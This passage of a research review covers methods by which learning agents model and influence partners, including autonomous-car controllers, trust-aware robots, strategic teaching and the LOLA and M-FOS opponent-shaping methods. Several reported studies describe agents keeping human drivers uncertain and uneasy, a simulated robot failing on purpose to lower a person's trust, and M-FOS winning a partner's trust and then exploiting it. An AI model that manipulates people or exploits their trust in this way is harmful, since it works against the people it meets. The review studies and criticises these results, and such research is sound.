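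These tasks also provide little evidence about how to win cooperation, because the target on the circle has no interests and the striker's only goal is to beat the blocker. Neither has to choose between a private gain and a larger joint one, as players in a prisoner's dilemma do. The method could be applied to that game by treating each round as an encounter. Against tit for tat, the last round fully determines the partner's next move, so a planner that learned this rule and maximised the second objective would cooperate steadily whenever δ was above 2/3.

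Partners with longer memories are harder to learn. In a variant of the circle game, the target responded to where the planner had finished in most of the last several encounters, and Xie and colleagues gave the encoder a matching number of records. LILI's average reward fell from −0.72 to −0.90 with three encounters and to −4.49 with eleven, not much better than the ordinary learner's −5.16. LILI might therefore perform poorly with a partner whose trust builds up slowly. It did better with randomness, averaging −1.72 when the random variation in the target's steps was as large as the average step.

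### Keeping the partner's strategy still

LILI has to learn what strategies its partner has, what makes the partner switch and how to respond to each strategy, all while the strategy keeps changing. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, proposed making the problem easier by influencing the partner to stop switching. Their method, SILI, keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward to

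R_total = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁),

where d is the distance between the last two predicted strategies and β, usually 0.5, is the weight on stability. The researchers found that small errors in the predicted strategies made a continuous distance noisy. In most tasks they therefore sorted strategies into categories and set d to 1 if the category had changed and 0 otherwise.

One of the seven simulated tasks shows why the extra reward can help. A speaker knows which of three places a listener should go to, but the listener has to learn what the speaker's signals mean. If the listener passes close to the speaker, the speaker keeps the same code next time. Otherwise, the speaker may change the code. Passing close requires a detour that lowers the listener's immediate reward and helps only once the listener has learned the code. SILI began taking the detour after about 250 encounters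 and then learned to reach the right place. LILI discovered the detour after about 1,250 encounters, but stopped taking it when its task reward fell. SILI also did better than a learner that could see which code the speaker was using, because that learner still had to work out what each code meant while the codes kept changing.

A planner can stabilise a partner only if the partner has some strategy that it will keep when the planner behaves in a certain way. According to Wang and colleagues, the planner should lose nothing in the long run by doing this if that strategy is at least as good for the planner as any other. In most of their tasks, all strategies were equally good for the planner. The exception was a version of the circle game in which the only stable target was farther away than two unstable ones. SILI learned to go to the stable target, while the other methods kept chasing the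 nearer ones.

A stable partner may be uncooperative, since constant defection is perfectly stable. The table shows how the stability reward affects a planner's incentives in the prisoner's dilemma against a partner playing tit for tat. It gives the best plan for each range of δ, with β = 0.5 and a distance of 1 whenever the partner switches between cooperating and defecting.

| Best plan against tit for tat | Payoffs alone | With the stability reward |
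|---|---|---|
| Always defect | δ below 0.25 | δ below 0.38 |
| Alternate between cooperating and defecting | δ from 0.25 to 0.67 | δ from 0.38 to 0.45 |
| Always cooperate | δ above 0.67 | δ above 0.45 |

Alternation makes the partner switch every round, so the planner incurs the stability penalty each time and is more inclined to cooperate steadily. But bringing a defecting partner back to cooperation also incurs the penalty, so the planner needs more patience to leave mutual defection. The exact thresholds depend on the size of the penalty relative to the payoffs.

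### Partners that adapt in different ways

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner changes strategy by the same fixed rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops this assumption. Its encoder uses the last four encounters instead of one, so it may be able to infer how the current partner adapts as well as what the partner is likely to do next. During training, the simulated partner had a 1 per cent chance of changing its rule after each encounter, and the planner received no signal when this happened. Under some of the rules, the planner's behaviour had no effect on the partner's strategy.

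For a partner unlike any in training, the planner keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then samples action sequences it used with earlier partners, predicts the reward of each with the new partner, and carries out the best. In simulations, this method was faster than retraining everything. However, Parekh and colleagues note that it may fail if no sequence learned with earlier partners suits the new one.

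The researchers tested the method with 18 people. A robot pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower without knowing which order the robot wanted. Over 35 towers, RILI learned to space the blocks so that people tended to build the right one. SILI often put all four at about the same distance, so people had to choose an order at random. The researchers had told each participant which rule to follow, such as building from the top down, because they expected everyone to build from the bottom up otherwise. The experiment shows that the robot could discover and use a rule that a person was roughly following. It does not show that a robot can persuade a reluctant partner, because people had no stake in which tower they built.

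In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) gave the planner separate representations of the partner's strategy and its rule of adaptation. Their networks also output a standard deviation for each, which gives the policy a measure of the predictions' uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, the planner can choose an action that works fairly well with several strategies. In a circle game with about 300 different rules, this planner did about as well as one that could see the target, while LILI and SILI did no better than an ordinary learner that went to the centre and waited.

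Twenty-two people then played tag against both RILI and LILI by hiding on a circle. Each method learned from scratch over 15,000 rounds in total, and RILI caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI. The robot started in the upper half of the circle, so it did better when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. This is better evidence of influence on people than the air hockey results, although the robot led them to act against their aim of escaping.

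Parekh and Losey also derived a limit on how badly a trained planner should do with new partners. Scale the cost of an encounter from 0 to 1, and suppose that the planner has met N partners drawn at random from a population and no longer learns. With 95 per cent confidence, its average cost across the whole population exceeds its average cost with those N partners by at most

√[ (KL + ln(2√N / 0.05)) / 2N ],

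where KL measures how far training has moved the planner's predictions from their uninformative starting point. Even if KL were zero, this margin would be 0.26 after 40 partners and 0.06 after 1,000. The bound applies only to partners from the same population, and it limits the planner's cost without guaranteeing that its model of any partner is right.

### What a learned strategy leaves out

LILI's encoder computes its forecast from the last encounter alone, so it does not accumulate evidence as a Bayesian belief does. In the two-disposition example, the planner might cooperate in a round where the partner defects. If this was their first round and the planner began with even odds, its belief that the partner will be trusting next round should be 0.378. If the defection followed twenty rounds of mutual cooperation, the belief should still be above 0.999, because a trusting partner sometimes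 defects. An encoder that uses only the last round must give the same forecast in both cases. This limitation matters less when encounters have many steps, because the record of a single encounter may then reveal the partner's strategy clearly.

LILI also has no explicit measure of its uncertainty. The decoder predicts a range of outcomes, so the vector may carry some information about uncertainty, but nothing in LILI distinguishes a partner that behaves randomly from one whose strategy it has not yet learned. Only the second would be worth testing. Sagheb and colleagues therefore classify such methods as planning from a point estimate and placing no value on information. This may be slightly too strict, because a policy trained on reward across encounters could learn to test partners if doing so increased reward during training. But unlike a planner that uses a full belief, it could not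 calculate whether testing an unfamiliar partner would gain more reward than it lost.

The most serious problem is that the learned strategy may not match the partner's real one. Training rewards the encoder only for predicting what the planner will experience. For example, a planner that always cooperates earns 3 in every round from both an unconditional cooperator and a partner playing GRIM, so training does not push the encoder to distinguish them. More data would help only if it included rounds in which the planner defected.

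### Work since 2025

Later methods have fixed some of these faults. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent for a cooking game in which two players share a reward. The researchers trained an encoder and decoder on recorded games between artificial agents and grouped the resulting strategies into clusters. With a new partner, TALENTS predicts the partner's next action under each cluster and gives more weight to the clusters whose predictions match what the partner does. It can also recover quickly if the partner changes strategy. It outperformed earlier methods with unfamiliar partners, both human and artificial. In training, however, each simulated partner kept its strategy for the whole game, whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn that its own actions could change a partner's strategy.

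The controller that Mun and colleagues built for autonomous cars does plan to influence its partner, the other driver. It tracks 20 guesses about how defensive the driver thinks the car is, each with 50 guesses about the driver's current priorities, and reweights them as the driver acts. The weighted guesses form an explicit belief about the driver, but the researchers wrote the model of the driver by hand. To plan in real time, the car replaces the guesses with their averages. If half of them describe a driver who will yield and half describe one who will push ahead, the average may describe a driver who would do neither.

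Researchers have also returned to deliberate testing. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot steers people towards situations that reveal their goals, but it assumes those goals stay fixed. Sagheb and colleagues' full model allows both testing and influence because it plans with a belief over the partner's strategy and the rule by which the partner changes it.

| Method | Source of the partner model | Explicit uncertainty | Plans to change the partner's strategy | Plans with the value of information |
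|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILI (2020) | Learned | No | Yes | No |
| RILI, extended version (2022) | Learned | Yes | Yes | No |
| TALENTS (2025) | Learned | Yes | No | No |
| Full model of Sagheb and colleagues (2025) | Designers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controller of Mun and colleagues (2026) | Designers | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these methods combines a learned model of the partner with planning that accounts for the value of information. Sagheb and colleagues compared their full model with the extended RILI in three simulated tasks, each with 50 simulated people who met the robot 100 times. The full model influenced the simulated people significantly more often in every task. RILI had to relearn their behaviour when they changed how they responded, while the full model planned for such changes. RILI may also have had too little data, since Parekh and Losey had trained it for 30,000 encounters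 in their own simulations.

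## Why influence fades over repeated encounters

A planner and its partner learn about each other as they interact. Earlier experiments had shown that a robot can influence people the first few times they meet it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this influence lasts. Each participant met the same autonomous car 36 times in simulated traffic, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

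The car scored more points the slower the person drove and lost 10 points in a collision. People scored points for speed and lost 100 in a collision, so their only shared goal with the car was avoiding a crash. The car planned each encounter from scratch, using the leader-and-follower method described earlier.

Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals, after practising on empty roads until they reached expert-level scores. The table compares each group's first and last encounters. Negative values mean people passed more often, or got further along the road, in the last encounter than in the first.

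| | Online: choosing to pass | In person: distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | Z = −5.80, p < 0.001 | t = −5.95, p < 0.001 |
| Highway | Z = −4.58, p < 0.001 | t = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.84, p < 0.001 | t = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.16, p = 0.248 | t = −5.6, p < 0.001 |

People yielded to the car at first but did so less by the end. The exception was the roundabout in the online study, where people rarely yielded even at the start, so the car had little influence to lose. They may have thought they had the right of way. In the in-person study, the decline was clearest at the roundabout.

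The study had no comparison group that drove near a car that was not trying to slow them down. Some of the change may therefore come from participants learning to drive near any other car, which they could not have learned by practicing on empty roads.

Drivers also treat real autonomous cars differently from human-driven ones. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, analysed traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo left a median gap of 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to brake, or they may have judged correctly that it needs less room. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo. Each recording lasts only nine seconds, so the data cannot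 show whether individual drivers became bolder with experience.

### What the car failed to predict

The car's model left out the long-term dynamics, the level of the two-level model that describes how people's reactions change. When drivers began to ignore the car or steer around it, its model still predicted that they would slow down, so the car kept making the same move.

Drivers might stop yielding to the car as they learn how it behaves. Suppose that pushing past the car gains a driver 5 points and a collision loses 100. Pushing past is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. A driver who has never met the car can't be confident that the chance is that low, and the car's influence depends on this doubt. But if the car avoids a collision every time somebody challenges it, drivers eventually become confident enough to stop yielding.

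### Planning for people who learn

The first remedy that Sagheb and colleagues tried was to make the robot harder to predict. Their most successful version maximised

the robot's own reward + λ · H(b′),

where b′ is the person's belief at the next encounter about whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question it is 0 when the person is sure of the answer and 1, its maximum, when the person thinks both answers equally likely. The number λ sets how much the robot values the person's uncertainty compared with its own task.

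In simulation, this version slowed five kinds of artificial driver more than the original car did, and it also did better than a version that added random noise to the car's movements. However, three of the five kinds did not learn from one encounter to the next. Two imitated recorded human driving, and the third always gave its best response to the car's plan. Preventing drivers from learning about the car therefore can't explain the improvement with these three.

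The researchers then tested the idea on 11 people, who each walked back and forth across a room and crossed paths with two drones, 25 times each. One drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched unpredictably between a shorter and a longer distance, and it spent significantly less time backing away. The fixed-distance drone backed away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, which suggests it was losing influence, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore better evidence that unpredictability makes people yield than that influence fades without it.

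Sagheb and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that uses the full two-level model, first with the simulated driver described earlier, who starts to act first if the car merges too often. Over 100 encounters, the full planner slowed this driver more, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than the leader-and-follower car. It had a large advantage because its model already included the driver's two ways of behaving.

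Twenty people then drove alongside three cars: the leader-and-follower car, the same car with random noise added to its actions, and the full planner. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three cars influenced people at first, but people later found ways to get past the first two. The full planner could still slow them down on the highway and cross ahead of them at the intersection. In both settings, people covered significantly less distance with the full planner than with either of the other cars. The full planner also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

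People found the full planner the hardest of the three to predict, although its reward included no term for predictability. This was apparently a by-product of planning to slow down people who learn. Random noise did not have the same effect, presumably because people can still tell that a wobbling car is moving into the next lane.

### Trading influence against trust

Sagheb and colleagues asked the twenty drivers whether the cars were predictable and whether they had changed their own driving in response, but not whether they trusted the cars. Mun and colleagues made trust part of the design of BAIT, the controller discussed earlier. BAIT tracks a driver's slow-changing belief about how readily the car gives way, along with the driver's fast-changing strategy.

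Its two layers of weighted guesses form a *particle filter*, which gives more weight to strategies that explain the driver's last few actions. It weights the guesses about the driver's belief by those same actions and by the autonomous car's recent merges, because a driver whom the car has just cut off will probably think it assertive. The merges count only when the cars are close and the autonomous car is ahead, so that ordinary driving does not distort the estimate.

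When BAIT plans, it predicts how its actions will change the driver's belief, φ, and calculates two costs:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

Here φ is the driver's belief about whether the car will give way, from 0 (sure it will push in) to 1 (sure it will give way), and H is the entropy of that belief. The controller minimises β times the first cost plus (1 − β) times the second, so it optimises only for influence at β = 1 and only for trust at β = 0.

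| What the driver believes | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly push in (φ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both are equally likely (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly give way (φ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A car set only to influence the driver therefore tries to keep the driver in doubt. It gains little from convincing the driver that it will always push in. The "trust" cost measures how predictable the driver finds the car, which may or may not match how much a real person trusts it.

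A separate rule limits the risk to the task. For each sequence of actions it considers, BAIT estimates the average cost of collisions and failed merges and adds one standard deviation as a safety margin. If the total exceeds a fixed threshold, BAIT adds a penalty of a billion, which effectively rules the sequence out. The car can trade influence against trust only among the remaining sequences.

An adaptive version uses the influence setting if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7. Otherwise, it uses the trust setting.

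### Is unpredictability the cause?

The researchers first ran BAIT with 30 simulated drivers, each of whom met it 20 times. They measured how far the drivers advanced, so a lower figure means the drivers yielded more. Drivers averaged about 1,534 with the pure influence setting and 1,958 with the pure trust setting, and the adaptive version fell between the two.

The trust setting makes a car both predictable and accommodating, and either could explain why drivers advanced further. Mun and colleagues therefore tested a variant that rewarded predictability but encouraged drivers to see the car as assertive. Drivers advanced 1,963, almost exactly as far as with the accommodating car. Mun and colleagues concluded that influence depends on whether drivers can predict the car, not on whether they expect it to push in.

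The result depends a lot on how the researchers programmed the simulated drivers. These drivers became cautious when the entropy of their belief rose above 0.75, which happens when φ is between about 0.21 and 0.79. They became aggressive when the entropy stayed below 0.70 for several steps, regardless of what they were sure the car would do. Even a driver who was certain that the car would push in would therefore speed up, although a real driver with that belief has good reason to slow down.

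The variant may also never have seemed assertive. If it used the same weights as the trust setting, changing the mind of a driver who expected it to give way would lower its cost by only 0.1. The driver would first have to pass through a state of doubt, which has a cost of 0.93. A controller that plans five steps ahead might never do this.

A predictable car can keep its influence if it responds to how people treat it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play 20 rounds of an online game in which two cars meet at a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way, but a person can push in first and force the autonomous car to back off. For one group, the autonomous car always gave way to avoid a crash. For the other, it honked when a person pushed in, then punished them in the next round by crossing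 the bridge very slowly.

The punishment followed tit for tat, so a driver who respected the right of way met a cooperative car in the next round. In the simplified game used to plan the punishment, pushing in gained the driver about 2 cents, and being punished cost the driver at least 8. Among the punishments that limited the driver's earnings to 2 cents, the planner chose the one that was best for the car. The car did not block the bridge forever, which would have hurt the driver more but also stopped the car from crossing.

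All 16 people who pushed in once with the cautious car did it again, compared with only 17 of 31 with the punishing car. One participant explained that anything gained by barging through "was quickly lost in the next round". The horn may have helped, since people in informal trials did not understand the car's reaction without it. People therefore exploit a car that predictably gives way, but a car that predictably responds to being pushed around can remain influential without being unpredictable.

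### Costs that the planner does not count

In the study of thirty people mentioned earlier, Mun and colleagues had each person meet each of three versions of BAIT 20 times. With the transparent version, which used the trust setting throughout, people advanced further as they learned to exploit it. People yielded significantly more to the adaptive version than to the transparent one, and about as much as to the pure-influence version.

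| Median rating | Transparent | Adaptive | Pure influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive version significantly more than pure influence, but its rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. They also found it as unsettling as the version that never tried to be transparent.

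The transparent car also gave way more than the others, so people may have trusted it for yielding rather than for being predictable. A predictable but assertive car would help separate these explanations, but the researchers tested one only in simulation. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that people might accept such a car. In their study, 85 per cent of people thought the punishing car drove fairly, close to the 91 per cent for the cautious one. However, people may consider a car fair without trusting it, and the participants were playing an online game about a bridge, with no risk to their safety.

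None of these ratings would change how the cars that Sagheb and colleagues built behave, because their reward counts only speed and collisions. If two cars slow drivers equally and crash equally often, they earn the same reward even if one frightens people. A planner may still protect its partner's trust if losing it would reduce later rewards, as when customers stop hiring a mechanic they distrust. But drivers can't choose which cars they meet on the road, and a driver who distrusts a car is more likely to yield to it, so the reward in this setting favours making people uneasy.

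A planner can model a person's trust without having trust as an objective. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats trust as the latent state of a POMDP. A robot and a person cleared a table together, and the person could step in if they feared that the robot would drop something. The robot learned to build trust by starting with plastic bottles, which were safe to drop, before it reached for a wine glass. Compared with a robot that took the glass first, this reduced interventions on the glass by 31 per cent in an online study with 201 people and by 71 per cent in a study with a real robot and 20 people.

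The researchers then simulated a robot that had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. The best plan was to reach for a can of fish first, to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would trust it less and take the glass themselves. This plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

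Lowering trust helped here because the person and robot shared a reward and the person trusted the robot too much. But a planner using the same calculation would also lower well-founded trust if that increased its reward. To protect trust for its own sake, a designer has to include it in the objective and decide how much weight to give it. BAIT does this with β, but it protects only its estimate of how predictable the driver finds the car, and people can be uncomfortable for other reasons.

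### From yielding to willing cooperation

Yielding is a form of compliance, since the driver would prefer to go first and gives way only to avoid a crash. This resembles the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve and both lose most if neither does. The driver's doubt about what the car will do helps the planner. With the numbers above, even a 5 per cent chance that the car will hold its course makes yielding the better choice.

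In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, doubt can have the opposite effect. Suppose a partner with a discount factor of 0.6 thinks the planner plays GRIM with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. If the partner cooperates until the planner defects, its expected discounted payoff is 7.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*). If it defects from the start, its expected payoff is 6.5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 1/2, so a planner that deliberately kept this partner uncertain would risk losing its cooperation.

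A driver and a cooperating partner may also learn opposite lessons from repeated encounters. A driver who challenges the car learns that yielding was unnecessary, so the car's influence fades. A partner that gains from cooperating can learn that it was worthwhile, and so have a reason to continue. Experience can still undermine cooperation, as in the fixed-length experiments where people learned to defect a little earlier each time.

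Research also suggests that the driving results do not apply directly to robots that share a goal with people. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) found that a robot can help its team by withholding information when the interaction is short or people learn slowly from its actions. In the driving studies, by contrast, unpredictability was supposed to help in long interactions with people who learn. Studies reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people can come to trust a robot that makes mistakes at a steady rate, but can quickly lose trust in one that behaves unexpectedly.

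Pressure can also reduce what people would have given willingly. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), reported in *Distrust*, one person could set a minimum contribution for another. Setting a minimum signalled distrust and made the other person less motivated to contribute. Later replications with other students mostly found much smaller effects, so the loss of motivation may often be minor.

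Unpredictable prices would be a poor way for the petrol station owner to end the price war. Her rival will keep his price high only if he expects her to do the same, so she needs him to be able to predict her prices. She also needs him to expect a response if he undercuts her. Otherwise he may learn, as drivers did with the cautious car, that he can take advantage of her and lose nothing.

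## Shaping a partner that learns

Suppose the petrol station owner's rival lets a program set his prices. Every week the program changes its pricing rule slightly, in whichever direction would have earned more. It doesn't form opinions of her or hold grudges, but she can still influence it because her prices determine which changes look profitable.

*Shaping* means choosing one's behaviour to steer how another agent learns. The partner's latent state is now its *policy parameters*, the numbers that determine how likely it is to take each action in each situation, and the latent dynamics are its learning rule. Economists studied the same idea in people before machine-learning researchers did, and called it strategic teaching.

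### Strategic teaching

In many economic models of learning, players form expectations from what others have done, or repeat what has worked well, without considering how their own choices will affect what others learn. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) added players who forecast how such learners will adapt and may choose actions that teach them. This model described and predicted behaviour better than one without these players. Its learning-based account of reputation also predicted behaviour better than a version of the commitment-type approach that allows for noisy choices. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho) applied the idea to a long-run player who faces a group of short-run players. In both models, a planner can build a reputation with partners who do not use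 Bayes' rule.

To observe teaching directly, a researcher has to know what people expect as well as what they do. In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) had 64 students play two games with three actions each. Students played each game for 20 rounds with the same partner, then changed partners for the next game. In every round they chose an action and estimated how likely each of their partner's actions was, earning more for accurate estimates. Each game had only one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and no other outcome was better for both players.

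In this design, a teacher is someone who keeps choosing the equilibrium action even though another action would pay more given their own stated beliefs. In the first ten rounds, when people did not choose their best reply, they chose the equilibrium action 62 per cent of the time in one game and 46 per cent in the other, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In pairs that settled on the equilibrium, the first player to adopt it did so three to four rounds before their beliefs justified it. The second player's actions and beliefs changed at about the same time as each other.

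About half the pairs never settled, and many of these also had a teacher. Hyndman and colleagues counted 22 failed attempts at teaching of three or more rounds, lasting 5.6 rounds on average. In one pair, the teacher gave up after ten rounds. Her partner had tried the equilibrium action three times by then, and would have earned 37 per cent more by sticking with it after the first try.

The difference seems to be how fast the partner learned. The researchers fitted a rule in which each round counts γ times as much as the one after it, so a γ near 1 means a slow learner. The average was about 0.85 for people in pairs that failed, compared with 0.56 and 0.62 for followers in the two games. If a teacher switches to a new action after playing another for a long time, a partner with γ = 0.56 considers the new action more likely than not after two rounds, while a partner with γ = 0.85 needs five,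 about as long as the average failed attempt lasted.

People also taught less when the return was lower, as the investment rule predicts. In an earlier experiment that Hyndman and colleagues re-examined, pairs played one of four coordination games with a good and a bad equilibrium. When teaching required little sacrifice and the good equilibrium was much better, 53 per cent of pairs reached it, compared with 27 per cent when teaching required a large sacrifice and the gain was small.

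Another of the re-examined games resembles the prisoner's dilemma because its only equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome. Of 27 pairs, seven settled on the equilibrium and six on the better outcome. In all six, one player abandoned that outcome in the last round to earn more. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that people mostly teach for their own benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner can teach cooperation only to a partner that learns how its moves affect the planner's later moves. The learning agents in the rest of this section can learn this because they adjust whole strategies for the repeated game.

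### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Let θ₁ be the planner's policy parameters and θ₂ the partner's. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) are the total discounted rewards that each can expect if both keep their current policies. A *naive learner* treats the other agent's policy as fixed and moves its own parameters a small step uphill:

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient ∇₂V₂ lists how much V₂ would rise for a small increase in each of the partner's parameters, and η is the size of the step. If both agents learn this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting.

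LOLA, the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced, has the planner maximise its return after the partner's next step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The approximation holds for small steps. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses, Δθ₂ is itself a function of θ₁, because the partner's best direction depends on how the planner plays. An agent that merely predicted the step and replied to it would miss this. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which the planner changes its own policy:

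∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

- ∇₁V₁ is the direct effect of the planner's change on its own return. A naive learner would use this term alone.
- ∇₂V₁ is how much the planner gains if the partner's parameters change.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how a change in the planner's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns.
- η is how far the partner moves in one step.

The last three multiply together, as in the investment rule: the planner's influence on the partner, times what that influence is worth. The planner accepts a direct loss if the product outweighs it. (The exact derivative has one more term, because the planner's change also alters how much it gains from the partner's step. Foerster and colleagues leave it out to concentrate on the direction of the partner's learning.)

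A small example uses the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 from before. The partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The planner cooperates with probability x if the partner cooperated in the last round, and defects otherwise. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²

V₂ = 1 − y + 4xy − xy².

When x and y are both 0.2, the slope of V₁ in x is −0.24, so a naive planner reciprocates less. The slope of V₂ in y is −0.28, so the partner learns to cooperate less, and both drift towards defection.

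For a LOLA planner, ∇₂V₁ is 3.72 and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 3.6. If η is 0.1, the total gradient is −0.24 + 0.1 × 3.72 × 3.6 = 1.10, so the planner reciprocates more. With y at 0.2, the partner starts learning to cooperate once x passes 0.28. But the planner does not have to reciprocate fully, because any x above 1/2 keeps a fully cooperative partner cooperating. Just above 1/2, the planner earns almost 4 a round and the partner about 1.5. The same method can therefore lead to extortion, which the next section covers.

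### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five parameters: its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs were the same as in the LIO experiment, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The discount factor was 0.96.

Across 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, which means they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play was consistent with tit for tat 81 per cent of the time. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17, and their play was consistent with tit for tat 66 per cent of the time.

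A second test shows why an agent might adopt LOLA for selfish reasons.

| Average payoff per round | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more with either partner. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned. They took this as a sign that agents would not enter an arms race of ever deeper reasoning, but warned that a method that searches more widely than small gradient steps do might still exploit LOLA.

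### Three faults

LOLA's first fault is that it plans only one partner update ahead. If a partner needs many updates before it cooperates, the planner accounts for only the first small change.

The second fault is that the planner needs to know the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, including the size of its steps. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which the planner infers the parameters from the partner's moves. They used the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those that had to infer the parameters.

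The third fault appears when both agents use LOLA. Each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. Two LOLA agents may leave a stable point, a pair of policies to which naive learners would return after a small disturbance. At such a point, neither agent can gain by slightly changing its own policy, but each might gain if the other changed, so the shaping term can push both away.

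This can do a lot of harm in the game of chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version in which each player loses 100 if neither swerves, and a player who drives straight at a swerving partner gains 1. LOLA agents learned to drive straight to make the other swerve. This earned 0.94 against naive learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each.

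If each agent accounts for the other's shaping, the result is a regress, because each must differentiate through the other's learning step, which already differentiates through the first agent's step. *COLA* avoids this by looking for a pair of update rules that are consistent with each other. It no longer makes the mistaken assumption about the partner, but it still needs to know the partner's parameters and payoffs.

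### M-FOS: a whole learning history as one decision process

Lu and colleagues dealt with the short foresight by treating the partner's entire course of learning as a single decision process, in which each step is a complete episode of the original game.

| Part of the process | In M-FOS |
|---|---|
| State | Both agents' current policies |
| Action | The planner's policy for the next episode |
| Transition | The partner's learning rule updates its policy |
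| Reward | The planner's total payoff in the episode |

The planner learns by trial and error over many such histories:

1. A new partner starts with a random policy.
2. The two play an episode, the partner updates its policy, and the planner chooses a policy for the next episode. This happens 100 times.
3. The planner adds up its rewards and adjusts its way of choosing policies to raise the total.
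4. The process begins again with another new partner.

An early loss is therefore worth accepting if it raises the total reward over the whole history. One of the two training algorithms that Lu and colleagues used has a discount factor of 0.99 per episode. With that discount, a loss of 1 in the first episode is made up if it raises the reward in each of the other 99 episodes by only 0.016.

The planner needs no formula for how the partner learns, because it sees the effects of its choices in practice, but it has to practise on thousands of partners. The petrol station owner has only one rival and cannot reset him after a failed experiment, so she cannot use this method unless she can get a copy of his program.

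The table gives average scores in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments. M-MAML, a comparison method that Lu and colleagues devised, also looks 100 updates ahead, but it chooses only its starting policy and learns naively from then on.

| Planner | Score with a naive learner | Naive learner's score | Score with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
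| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.09 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 | −1.17 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.01 |

M-FOS scored higher against a naive learner than it would have under mutual cooperation, and left the learner worse off than mutual defection would have. It played tit for tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between a policy that gave the learner a reason to cooperate and one that defected. The learner changed its policy too slowly to keep up with the switches. M-FOS won trust and then exploited it, a plan that also worked in the two-disposition example when trust was easy to replace.

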